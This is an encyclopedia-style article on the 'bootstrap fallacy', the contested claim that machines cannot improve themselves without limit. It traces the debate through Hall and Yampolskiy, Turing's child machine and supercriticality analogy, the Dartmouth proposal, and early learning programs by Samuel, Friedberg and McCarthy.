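# The bootstrap fallacy: the dispute over whether a machine can learn and improve itself without limit

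## What the bootstrap fallacy is said to be

The bootstrap fallacy is a name used in artificial intelligence (AI) for the belief that a machine could learn and improve itself without limit. People who use the name think the belief is mistaken, mainly because attempts to build such a machine failed. From the 1950s on, researchers wrote one program after another that learned for a while and then stopped improving, even though it kept running.

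The standard source is John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), published in *Minds and Machines*. Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, reports that the dictum against unlimited self-improvement has "a fairly strong following" among AI researchers and cognitive scientists. The dictum is based, he writes, on decades of work on learning systems that stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. He contrasts this record with an old hope that machines could learn and improve themselves. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to write a simple "child machine" and educate it, and the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, regarded as the start of AI as a field, listed self-improvement among the problems to study.

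### Programs, search and learning

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written. Much of early AI consisted of programs that search, meaning they generate candidates one after another and test each. A chess program searches among moves. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead means checking some 810,000 sequences, and looking six moves ahead means checking more than 700 million. So programmers add heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at captures first". A heuristic shortens the search but doesn't guarantee that the program will find the best move, which may be a non-capture that the rule leaves until late in the search.

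A program learns when it changes something it has stored, based on its results, and then does better. For example, a chess program that loses several games after early pawn moves has learned if it lowers the value it gives to those moves and then wins more often. Self-improvement is a broader term for any change a system makes to its own knowledge, methods or code that improves its performance at its tasks.

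Self-improvement in this sense is ordinary, and it can end quickly. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) describes a program that makes other programs run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The figures are only illustrative, but the dictum's supporters have this pattern in mind, a real improvement followed by a plateau.

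### The image, and the word "fallacy"

A bootstrap is the loop at the top of a tall boot that helps the wearer pull it on. In the nineteenth century, lifting oneself off the ground by these loops was a common example of an impossible feat. A newspaper joked in 1834 that a Mr. Murphee would be able to lift himself over the Cumberland river by the straps of his boots. By 1860, a writer had compared the mind's attempt to analyse itself to the same feat.

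Computing later gave the word a more favorable sense. Since the 1950s engineers have used "bootstrap" for a small program that loads a larger one, which may load a larger one still, and "booting" a computer takes its name from this. The loader doesn't create the larger program, which is already stored on the disk. Some psychologists also use the metaphor approvingly. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* uses it for a uniquely human kind of learning, in which the end point goes qualitatively beyond the starting point.

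The label "bootstrap fallacy" makes sense only with the older meaning of "bootstrap". Yampolskiy keeps that meaning in coining the term "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He worries that a system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot work out how a squirrel's brain operates.

"Fallacy" is a strong word for this charge. In logic, a fallacy is an error in reasoning, and the conclusion may still be true. People who use the label here mean that the conclusion, that a machine can learn and improve itself without limit, is false. They generalize from experience, arguing that because certain learning machines stopped improving, every possible learning machine would. Hall accepts that this is "unequivocally true of many specific learning machines" and treats the step from many machines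 to all of them as the interesting question. In 2007 he granted that the experimental evidence so far supported the generalization, but he also knew that such generalizations can be wrong. By his account in a 2006 essay, *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, scientific opinion still held powered flight to be impossible for about four years after the Wright brothers had flown.

Experience of this kind cannot settle the matter in either direction. Even if a thousand programs have stalled, the next one might not. A program that kept improving for fifty years would show that not all programs stall early, but it could still reach a limit in year fifty-one. Yampolskiy expects the debate to continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or demonstrates a working example. If "without limit" is meant strictly, even a working example would need an accompanying argument that the program will never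 reach a limit.

Hall also uses the label slightly inconsistently. In his abstract it refers to the claim that an indefinitely self-improving system is possible, but in the body of the article it seems to refer to the dictum that denies this. The abstract's usage is more natural, since people usually call a view a fallacy when they disagree with it.

### A thin paper trail

The dictum has a strong following but rarely appears in print. Hall cites no source for the label, and searches of the web and of preprint archives for "bootstrap fallacy" and "bootstrapping fallacy" turn up his article and two papers by Yampolskiy, but nothing earlier. The article grew out of a talk Hall gave under the same title, "Self-improving AI: An Analysis", at AI@50, the fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006 (programme reproduced in SemiWiki, 2018). He may have used the label slightly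 earlier in chapter 7 of his book *Beyond AI*, which was due out in May 2007, a few months before the article. In an essay of March 2006, he calls a program that "learns and extends itself" the key watershed in AI, but does not use the label.

Yampolskiy's two papers add less than they seem to. He lists "bootstrap fallacy" among his keywords, next to "autogenous intelligence", which looks like an echo of Hall's keyword "autogeny". The term appears in only one sentence of the text, where he reports that critics explain the lack of any sustained self-improving process by saying that researchers have "fallen victims of the bootstrap fallacy". He cites only Hall for this. The conference version of the same year, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, repeats the sentence word for word. The critics' explanation is circular if the failures are also the evidence that the belief is a fallacy.

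The objection and the image were both circulating before 2007. *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, a mailing-list post of 1999, discusses small self-improving programs in the language Lisp that got stuck. It says that human beings are quite likely just as limited, and expresses doubt that anyone could ensure that a self-improving AI would escape local optima, points from which every small change makes things worse although something better lies further off. A commenter on Slashdot (2005), a technology forum, used the heading "baby bootstrap" for the idea that a network with enough data and time would become intelligent by itself. Hall also writes as if reporting a familiar conversation when he names the programs that people "most often" mention in connection with the bootstrap fallacy (AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs of the 1970s and 1980s). Perhaps the label was used mainly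 in conversation. The printed evidence for it comes from one author, though many people held the opinion it names.

The dispute continues in recent literature in different terms. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the field's most contested empirical question as whether systems that train on data they have generated themselves improve indefinitely or degrade. The "bootstrap paradox" in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) is a different idea, the worry that an AI trained on existing human knowledge can only recombine that knowledge, including its mistakes. This worry is about the starting material and would apply even to a machine that never modified itself.

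### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that machines can improve themselves may mean any of these:

1. A machine can learn. A mail filter that catches more spam after its owner has corrected it a few hundred times is example enough.
2. A machine can reach human level. Turing meant his child machine to get there by schooling.
3. A machine can build its equal. Hall imagines a human-level AI that creates another human-level AI.
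4. A machine can improve itself without limit. Picture a mathematics program that, whatever grade of problem it has mastered, will in time master the next grade as well.
5. A machine would improve itself explosively. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that designs a better machine, which designs a better one again, in a runaway that he called an intelligence explosion.

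The bootstrap fallacy concerns unlimited improvement. A person can accept that machines learn, that they will match human beings, and even that they will build machines as capable as themselves, and still hold that there is a limit to how far any machine can improve.

Hall's example shows why. Suppose that humans can, given long enough, create an artificial intellect equal to their own. By assumption that machine can do what they did, so it can create another intellect of the same level, which can create another. This chain can continue forever without any machine exceeding the human level. Improvement requires an extra premise, that a builder at any given level can produce something above that level. Even this premise doesn't establish that improvement is unlimited, because the steps may shrink. A series of machines that score 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each closing half the remaining gap to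 100, improves forever but never reaches 100. Hall concludes that many of the usual arguments about whether human-level AI is possible have no bearing on whether improvement has a limit.

Unlimited improvement need not be fast, either. Suppose the mathematics program masters its first grade in one day, and each further grade takes twice as long as the one before. It has mastered *n* grades after 2ⁿ − 1 days, so ten grades take just under three years and twenty take about 2,870 years. This improvement has no limit, but it is too slow to be called an explosion. Improvement can also be fast but limited. A machine could double its ability every week for a year and then stop improving. Yampolskiy similarly argues that the laws of nature put an upper bound on computation, but that present machines are probably very far below it, so a process that does end could still produce what would look like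 superintelligence to us now.

Definitions in the literature often combine these matters. Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement as getting better at getting better, and adds that in theory such a system escapes diminishing returns, makes ever more substantial improvements and is therefore open-ended. The slow mathematics program would not meet this definition, though it never stops. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) instead requires that an AI, once created, improve itself autonomously and continually, and do so better than its human creators can improve it. It counts its own systems as meeting this test, though "only through brute force", with large quantities of machine-made data and machine-run research making up for lower quality. Because the test compares the machine with human engineers, a machine may pass it for years without anyone having shown that its improvement has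 no limit.

### Universality

Hall calls the disputed capability universality, a term he borrows from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Simple devices, such as a basic pocket calculator, fall below the threshold of universality and can do only a fixed set of jobs. All machines above it can compute the same things and differ only in speed and storage. Hall asks whether learning has a similar threshold, "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit".

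Every ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, but it does not improve itself until someone gives it a program for doing so. If a universal learner can exist as a program, the laptop could run it, perhaps very slowly, but this does not mean that the laptop or its owner could find that program.

The phrase "given enough time and memory" matters for learners too. No physical machine has endless memory, so if the size of the universe counted as a limit, unlimited self-improvement would be impossible from the outset and the decades of stalled programs would be irrelevant. The dispute is about limits that come from how a learner works, which more time and memory would not remove. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a related threshold in present-day systems, the formal capacity a system must have for its self-improvements to compound instead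 of degenerating. It looks for this capacity in the system's ability to refer to itself.

A faster mind is not necessarily a more universal one, though the two are easy to confuse. Hall supposes a human-level AI that does not improve itself and simply moves to new hardware after ten years of Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing power. He reckons it would then work 1,000 times as fast as a person, which assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year; a doubling every two years would give a factor of only 32. At 1,000 times human speed, it would read an average book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall admits that it is hard not to call such a machine more powerful than a human being. Yet if there are ideas that a human mind could never form, however long it lived, this machine could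 not form them either, although it would reach that limit sooner.

The remaining questions for Hall are whether a universal level of learning exists and whether human beings have reached it. He collects three arguments against universality and six for it.

- Against: the argument from animals, whose learning has a clear ceiling; from experience, meaning the stalled programs; and from inductive bias, the built-in preference for some generalizations over others that any learner needs.
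- For: the arguments from algorithmic probability, a mathematical ideal of prediction; from biological self-reproduction; from evolution; from the subjective sense that one could go on learning; from human uniqueness among the animals; and from the scientific community.

Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most compelling, and he concludes that universality is possible.

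## Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposes educating a machine in the seventh and last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The earlier sections set up a test he called the imitation game and answer objections. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough to leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He discusses how to build such a machine only in the last section, where he admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

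### Why not write the adult mind by hand?

Turing did not expect the hardware to be the obstacle. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the low end, guessing that most of the space holds visual impressions. He thought a billion digits should be enough for the imitation game, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer then held about 165,000, but he considered ten million practicable with existing techniques. He was even less worried about speed, since some machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

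That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years would write 1,095 million digits, just above his billion. This assumes work every day of the year. At 250 working days a year, the total falls to 750 million. Turing also adds the condition that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the centenary of Turing's birth in 2012, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton thinks that Turing must have known from his work on an early computer, the pilot ACE, how much of a program is thrown away during debugging. Turing commented that some quicker method seemed desirable.

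### The notebook and the teacher

Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write just the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He added that mechanism and writing are almost the same thing for this purpose. A pupil who learns long division gains a method, so what the teacher writes on the blank sheets becomes part of how the machine works.

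How much labour this saves depends on how small the mechanism is. The sixty programmers would finish it in 167 days if it made up one per cent of the billion digits, but would need almost 23 years if it made up half. Turing had no measurement of its size and only hoped that it was small, a hope that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, later attacked in his criticism of "baby machines". Turing assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

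Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another and compares. Turing likens this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an intelligent experimenter can spot an advantage without waiting to see what survives, and because the changes needn't be random. If a machine keeps forgetting words it learnt the day before, evolution could fix the fault only through a lucky mutation, but the experimenter can look for the cause and repair it.

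In Turing's scheme, each machine learns from its lessons, but a human experimenter, not the machine, improves the design of the child program between one machine and the next. Those improvements therefore depend on the experimenter's intelligence.

Turing describes learning within a single machine as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion. He recommends giving the machine a random element, and illustrates the choice with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count upwards, or pick numbers at random. The only answer is 81, so counting finds it on the 31st try, while random picking with repeats would need about 150 tries on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions and a systematic search might first have to cross a huge region that contains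 none. If one behaviour in ten would satisfy the teacher, random trials need ten attempts on average, wherever the good ones lie. Turing thought satisfactory behaviours were probably very numerous.

On this account, though, such a search ends once the machine finds behaviour that satisfies its teacher, unless the teacher becomes more demanding or another criterion takes over.

Turing had tried a little of this himself. His 1948 report, also called *Intelligent Machinery*, describes a machine whose next step depends on its current situation, the input signal and what he calls its character. Pleasure signals tend to fix the character as it is. Pain signals tend to disrupt it, so that features that had become fixed change or vary at random again. The report was not published in his lifetime. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the 1950 article is best read as its successor. In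 that article, Turing says he taught one child machine a few things, but that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### How much a reward can teach

Turing argued that reward and punishment can be only part of the teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The natural unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One answer separates two cases, two separate four, and *n* separate 2ⁿ, so twenty answers can pick out one item from 1,048,576.

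His example is "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. If all 26 letters are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A pupil who asks sensible questions ("Is it in the first half of the alphabet?") needs at most five per letter, and about half of the answers will be blows. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters, not counting spaces, so it contains about 127 bits on this reckoning. The child would need at least 127 questions to be sure of this one line, and would receive about sixty blows.

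A pupil who asks bad questions learns less from each answer. Going through the alphabet with "Is it A?" and "Is it B?" takes more than 13 questions per letter on average, and the first answer carries only about 0.24 bits because it is nearly always "no". Turing's figure of one bit per signal is therefore a maximum. A pupil who already knows English needs far fewer answers from the teacher, since there is little doubt about the letter that follows "burnin".

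A teacher who had to supply all of Turing's billion binary digits through rewards and punishments would need at least a billion signals, which would take almost 32 years at one per second, day and night. This is hardly better than using the sixty programmers. Muggleton thinks the passage anticipates the theory of learnability that Leslie Valiant developed in the 1980s. In Muggleton's summary of that theory, a machine that starts from nothing and sees only positive and negative examples can effectively learn only fairly small chunks of knowledge, although with enough examples it can learn them to any desired accuracy.

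Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher gives orders in a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments first teach the machine to obey these orders. After that, one typed sentence can replace a hundred or more signals. He sketches a machine with a built-in system of logic. When the teacher types "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said this. It has also stored the statement that everything the teacher says is true. It combines the two to derive the command to do its homework, and it is built to carry out any command it has classed as well established.

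The limit on reward applies only to what the teacher conveys by reward, not to what a machine might observe for itself or work out from what it has already stored, so it isn't an argument against unlimited self-improvement. It does count against the simplistic view that a child machine would need only a blank program and a stream of praise and blame.

### How the rules of a machine can change

Turing also raises a difficulty with the idea of a learning machine. The rules a computer follows completely describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they never change. This makes it hard to see how the machine could learn.

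Turing accepts that a machine's basic rules stay fixed, but replies that learning changes humbler rules, which are valid only for a short time. A game program, for example, might have two fixed rules: play the move with the highest stored score, and after a loss subtract one point from the score of every move played. The program may open with a pawn today and a knight next month, because the scores have changed while the two fixed rules have not. Muggleton explains that this is possible because a universal computer can treat rules as data and so alter them like any other stored item.

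The answer removes the contradiction, but how far the short-lived rules can develop still depends on the fixed ones. The game program above can change only its scores. If winning requires a plan that can't be expressed as scores for single moves, it won't find the plan however many games it plays. A machine whose fixed rules let it write any program into its store isn't limited in this way, although it may never find the right program. Turing suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but doesn't develop it. The parallel fits his distinction because ordinary laws change while the Constitution stays in place. But the Constitution also sets out how it can be amended, and a machine could likewise have rules that are stable for years and still open to revision.

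In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk, Turing goes further into how a child machine might work. The machine keeps a chronological memory of every statement made to it or by it and every move in its games, with indexes of, for example, the words used or patterns on a Go board. It makes choices by looking up what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. When the evidence is mixed, it can at first use a crude rule, such as counting votes. Turing expected that, at a very late stage of its education, the machine would have investigated the matter itself and arrived at a more sophisticated rule.

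In that last step the machine improves its own way of choosing, which benefits every later choice, but Turing treated it as a refinement. He thought crude rules would probably work reasonably well, and pointed out that engineers sometimes solve problems with very rough rules of thumb.

### Subcritical and supercritical minds

Turing comes closest to the modern dispute in an analogy he draws when discussing Ada Lovelace's 1842 objection that a computing machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. On this view, he says, an idea put into a machine produces a response and then dies away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer has struck. He compares this to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, below the critical size. A neutron that enters the pile causes a disturbance that eventually fades, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys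 the pile.

Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. In the small proportion that are supercritical, one idea may lead to a whole theory made up of second, third and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

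Mathematicians call a process of this kind a branching process. Let *m* be the average number of further ideas to which each idea leads. One idea then gives *m* ideas in the first generation, *m*² in the second, and so on. When *m* is below 1, the expected total, counting the original idea, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

A mind with *m* = 0.5 ends up with two ideas for each one it receives, counting the original. With *m* = 0.9 it gets ten, and with *m* = 0.99 a hundred. Just below the threshold, a slight improvement in the mind greatly increases its output, but the output is still finite. Above the threshold, the sum is infinite. With *m* = 1.1, the fiftieth generation contains 117 ideas on average.

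Even above the threshold, the line of thought started by a single idea may die out. Suppose each idea leads to two more with probability 0.55 and to none with probability 0.45, so that *m* is 1.1. The chance that a line eventually dies out is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. With ten independent starting ideas, the chance that every line dies out is about 13 per cent. A supercritical mind might therefore look unproductive to someone who saw it receive only one or two ideas.

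The analogy covers the number of ideas but not their worth. A trivial program that answers every number with two larger numbers has *m* = 2 but does not improve at anything. Turing was aware of the general problem, and in the 1951 talk he dismisses a machine that produces all possible statements, because it would produce true and false ones about equally often and its verdicts would be worthless. An interesting supercritical machine would need *m* above 1 when only good new ideas are counted. It would also need to keep *m* above 1 as the easy ideas run out, but the formula assumes that *m* is constant.

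A subcritical mind can keep producing ideas as long as someone keeps supplying it with new ones. If a mind with *m* = 0.9 receives one new idea every day, it will in the long run have ten a day. A pupil at a good school is in this position. The main difference between the two kinds of mind is that only a supercritical one can keep going without outside ideas.

Turing called this passage and the analogy that follows it "recitations tending to produce belief", and did not claim to have shown that a machine can cross the threshold. In 2012 Muggleton wrote that AI researchers had explored most of the challenges in Turing's article, but that supercriticality was still entirely open.

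### What Turing claimed

Turing believed that a machine could improve itself. In his 1950 article, he wrote that a machine can observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively, and he called this a possibility of the near future. He also imagined that a machine might, by itself, generalize from experience to rules about how to reason, such as a rule against using a slow method where a faster one is known. He thought such rules make the difference between a brilliant reasoner and a "footling" one.

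Turing also believed that machines would overtake people. In the heretical talk, he said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he called it a real danger that machines might think more intelligently than we do, and said that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. His dates varied widely with what he was predicting. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that in a 1952 radio discussion he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance in the game with no questions barred.

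Surpassing human beings is still a limited achievement, and Turing pictured a machine doing it with a teacher's help. He wanted to hand the machine over to a highly competent schoolmaster who knew nothing detailed about its inner workings. He thought such an education was essential in practice for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. But he considered it cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine, to arrange its experiences so that they automatically built it up into a form intended in advance.

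The later stages are social as well. Turing says the machines would pull ahead partly because they would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. In his 1948 report, he likewise holds that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques.

In the 1950 article and the two talks of 1951, Turing does not discuss whether improvement would eventually stop, either for one machine or for a whole society of them. Two of his remarks could be misread as claims that it would not. In the BBC talk he says he believes that "no such bounds can be set", but he is referring to human characteristics that a machine could supposedly never imitate, such as writing good English. In the article, while discussing what mathematical logic implies for machines, he says that there might be men cleverer than any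 given machine, but then other machines cleverer again, "and so on". That series has no obvious end, but it runs from one machine to another. He says in the same passage that any particular machine has limited powers, because there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all, however much time it has.

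## Self-improvement at Dartmouth and in the first learning programs

In August 1955, five years after Turing's article, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories drafted a request to the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on what they called artificial intelligence. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955).

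### Three sentences on self-improvement

The Dartmouth proposal covers self-improvement in three sentences, as the fifth of seven numbered topics. It says that a truly intelligent machine will "probably" do things that "may best be described as self-improvement". It adds that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that the question can likely be studied abstractly as well. It doesn't name the schemes or mention limits or speed, so a machine that improved itself once and then stopped would fit the description.

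*AI prediction case study 1*, a later assessment of the proposal as a forecast, concludes that all the proposed tasks turned out much harder than the proposers had claimed. They had claimed very little about self-improvement, however. They hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems, so the summer could have counted as a success without any progress on self-improvement.

In 1951, the British physicist Donald MacKay described an artefact that forms hypotheses from experience, including hypotheses about "its own mechanism for generating hypotheses" (Mendon-Plasek, 2023, *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*). Such a machine could improve its way of learning as well as its knowledge. McCarthy expected MacKay at Dartmouth for the whole summer, but MacKay didn't come.

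The proposers' individual research plans, attached to the typescript, discuss learning in more detail. Minsky thought it easy to design a machine that learns by trial and error from a signal of success or failure. But he wrote that unless the machine could also form abstractions from what it senses, it would advance only by "painfully slow steps" and in general would not reach a high level of behavior. As a remedy, he proposed a machine that builds a model of its environment and tries out solutions in the model before acting.

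Rochester wanted to build a machine that showed originality. He thought that when all the reasonable methods fail, the machine has to try something unreasonable, and that it would probably need randomness to overcome the "shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". But he warned that crude randomness, such as executing a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, would probably produce chaos until the machine hit a stop instruction. McCarthy planned an artificial language in which a machine could refer to itself and describe its progress on a problem, as a speaker of English can.

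### The summer of 1956

The foundation granted about half of the money. Grace Solomonoff reconstructs the workshop from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. It ran from about 18 June to 17 August, and three to eight people came to a typical session. Only Minsky, McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff, a researcher from New York, stayed throughout. McCarthy had hoped for joint work on a common problem, but he explains in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that this didn't happen mainly because everyone already had a research agenda and kept to it. He says in an earlier recollection, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), that only two groups had results from actual programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned checkers.

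Ray Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956) is the workshop paper that deals most directly with self-improvement. It describes an unbuilt machine that is given worked arithmetic examples, laid out as arrays of digits, and then has to fill in a blank. The machine looks for small patterns that have held so far, such as "below a 1 stands another 1". It keeps the patterns that predict well, combines them into new ones, and tests those. Solomonoff thought the machine "particularly adapted" to improving itself, because the rules for making new patterns were in many cases identical to the patterns themselves. It could therefore work on its own rules as it worked on digits.

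This applied only to an extended version that Solomonoff had merely outlined. The simplified machine, whose responses to twenty sample problems he worked out on paper, could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. A single error in the examples could ruin much of its predictive ability. He was also unsure whether it would learn to add if the examples didn't show the carried digits.

Others at the workshop raised difficulties with learning. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby talked about his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rearranged its own connections until it was stable. Because it kept no memory of earlier solutions, a homeostat that had learned to handle situation A and then situation B took as long to relearn A as it had the first time. Ray Solomonoff noted that a program of McCarthy's was to work in one system of formal logic, and that any rules about program improvement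 it learned there would probably be useless for solving trigonometric identities.

The notes that Grace Solomonoff reports contain no objection to self-improvement as such, and no claim that it could go on without limit. McCarthy worried about how long Ray Solomonoff's machine would have to search. The engineer Julian Bigelow was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could become in a few years. The record is incomplete, since the group wrote no joint report and most of the daily notes come from two people. Even so, there is no good reason to date the dispute to 1956. Good's and Minsky's forecasts of rapid self-improvement date from the 1960s, and critics could point to decades of stalled programs only later.

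### Samuel's checkers player

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) gives the fullest early account of a program that learns. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Samuel tried two ways of making it learn.

In rote learning, the program stores positions from its games together with the scores that its look-ahead produced. Suppose it searches three moves ahead and reaches a position already stored with a three-move score. That score takes account of three further moves, so the search effectively reaches six moves ahead with little more computation than a three-move search. As the program gains experience, it bases new stored scores on earlier ones, which extends its effective look-ahead further.

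The magnetic tape for Samuel's checkers program came to hold about 53,000 positions. The program learned to play a very good opening and to recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least twenty times as many positions, or over a million, and that collecting them would take too much machine time. More time and memory would have raised this limit, but checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and a 1950s machine could store only a tiny fraction of them.

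Samuel's second method, which he called generalization, doesn't depend on seeing the same position twice. The program scores a position by a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆,

where each *f* measures a feature of the board, such as control of the centre or the number of available moves, and each *w* is a weight that the program can change. Advantage in pieces counts separately and has a fixed weight, to give the program a sense of direction. Two copies of the program play each other. One of them, Alpha, adjusts its weights as it plays, while Beta keeps its weights for the whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta takes over its weights.

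Alpha can learn before the game ends. It scores the current position directly, then compares that score with the one it gets by looking ahead. If the look-ahead score is higher, the direct score was too low, and Alpha gives more weight to the features that counted in the position's favor. It moves a feature that repeatedly proves uninformative into reserve and replaces it with another.

Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat its programmer in eight or ten hours of play. Fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable. It played the middle game well but remained weak in openings and endings, the opposite of the rote-learning program.

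Samuel had drawn up the list of 38 features himself, and the program used 16 of them at a time. That allows about 22 billion different selections, each with endless possible weights. But if good play depended on something that no combination of the 38 could measure, the program could not discover it, however many games it played. Samuel acknowledged the objection that the program should invent its own features, and replied that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

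Longer self-play also sometimes made the program worse. Samuel responded by setting its largest weight to zero and letting it recover, which he thought moved the program out of a local optimum. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest another explanation. Alpha adjusted its weights to make its direct scores agree with its look-ahead scores, but the scores could agree and still have little to do with winning. For example, if a program gave every position the same score, its scores would agree perfectly but be useless for choosing moves.

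It is also hard to tell how much of the program's strength came from learning. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes on Samuel's Dartmouth talk, the 1956 version played well even when its evaluation was "seriously wrong", which suggests that much of its strength came from looking ahead. Samuel also kept improving the program by hand for years. In 1965, Grace Solomonoff reports, the world champion W. F. Hellman beat it in all four of their correspondence games, and it drew only one hurried game played over the board. Its success against Samuel nevertheless started an argument between him and the mathematician Norbert Wiener over whether machines can go beyond what their makers put into them.

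### Friedberg's random programs

Samuel's program could change only numbers and its choice of features. Richard Friedberg, also at IBM, let a machine change its own instructions and reported the results in *A Learning Machine* (1958). He simulated a tiny computer whose program had 64 instructions of 14 bits each, so about 5 × 10²⁶⁹ programs were possible. Friedberg made every 14-bit pattern a legal instruction and stopped any run that took too long, which avoided the breakdown that Rochester had predicted for random instructions.

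The computer received a few input bits and had to leave the right answer in a particular place. The learner, which was not told how to solve the task, kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 positions in the program, one in use and one in reserve. When the answer was right, it gave credit to the instructions in use. When answers were wrong, it tended to swap out instructions with little credit, and it occasionally replaced an instruction with a random new one.

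The learner did solve some extremely simple tasks on one or two bits. But by Minsky's reckoning, it took about 1,000 times as long as a search that writes a completely new random program for every attempt and remembers nothing. In a second paper (1959), Friedberg, Bradford Dunham and James North modified the learner and gave it some useful instructions to start with, which made it only a little slower than random search. They were encouraged that versions with the credit mechanism generally did better than versions without it.

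Friedberg's machine matters to the wider dispute because it could represent a correct program for each of its tasks, yet in most cases failed to find one in reasonable time. Samuel's checkers player, by contrast, had no way to represent a new feature. Being able to rewrite every instruction gave Friedberg's machine more programs to search through but no guidance on where to look.

### The Advice Taker

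McCarthy thought a machine should first be able to learn by being told. In *Programs with Common Sense*, he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and draw conclusions from them. He presented the paper in 1958 at a symposium in Teddington, England, and the proceedings appeared in 1959, though Hall dates the paper to 1969. McCarthy recalls that his ideas on the subject were still too ill-formed to present at Dartmouth.

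McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The program is given sentences stating that its user is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. Other sentences state that one can walk within the home and drive within the county. From these the program should derive a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. If someone adds the sentence "The car is at the garage", it should stop recommending the drive, without any change to its code. This is close to Turing's idea of teaching a machine through orders in a symbolic language, except that the Advice Taker receives mostly facts.

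In 1958, McCarthy also listed what a system would need to reach human-level intelligence. All but its most routine behavior had to be improvable, including the mechanism that makes the improvements, which amounts to requiring recursive self-improvement. He wanted the system to recognize partial success as well, since clear successes and failures are too rare on hard problems to learn much from.

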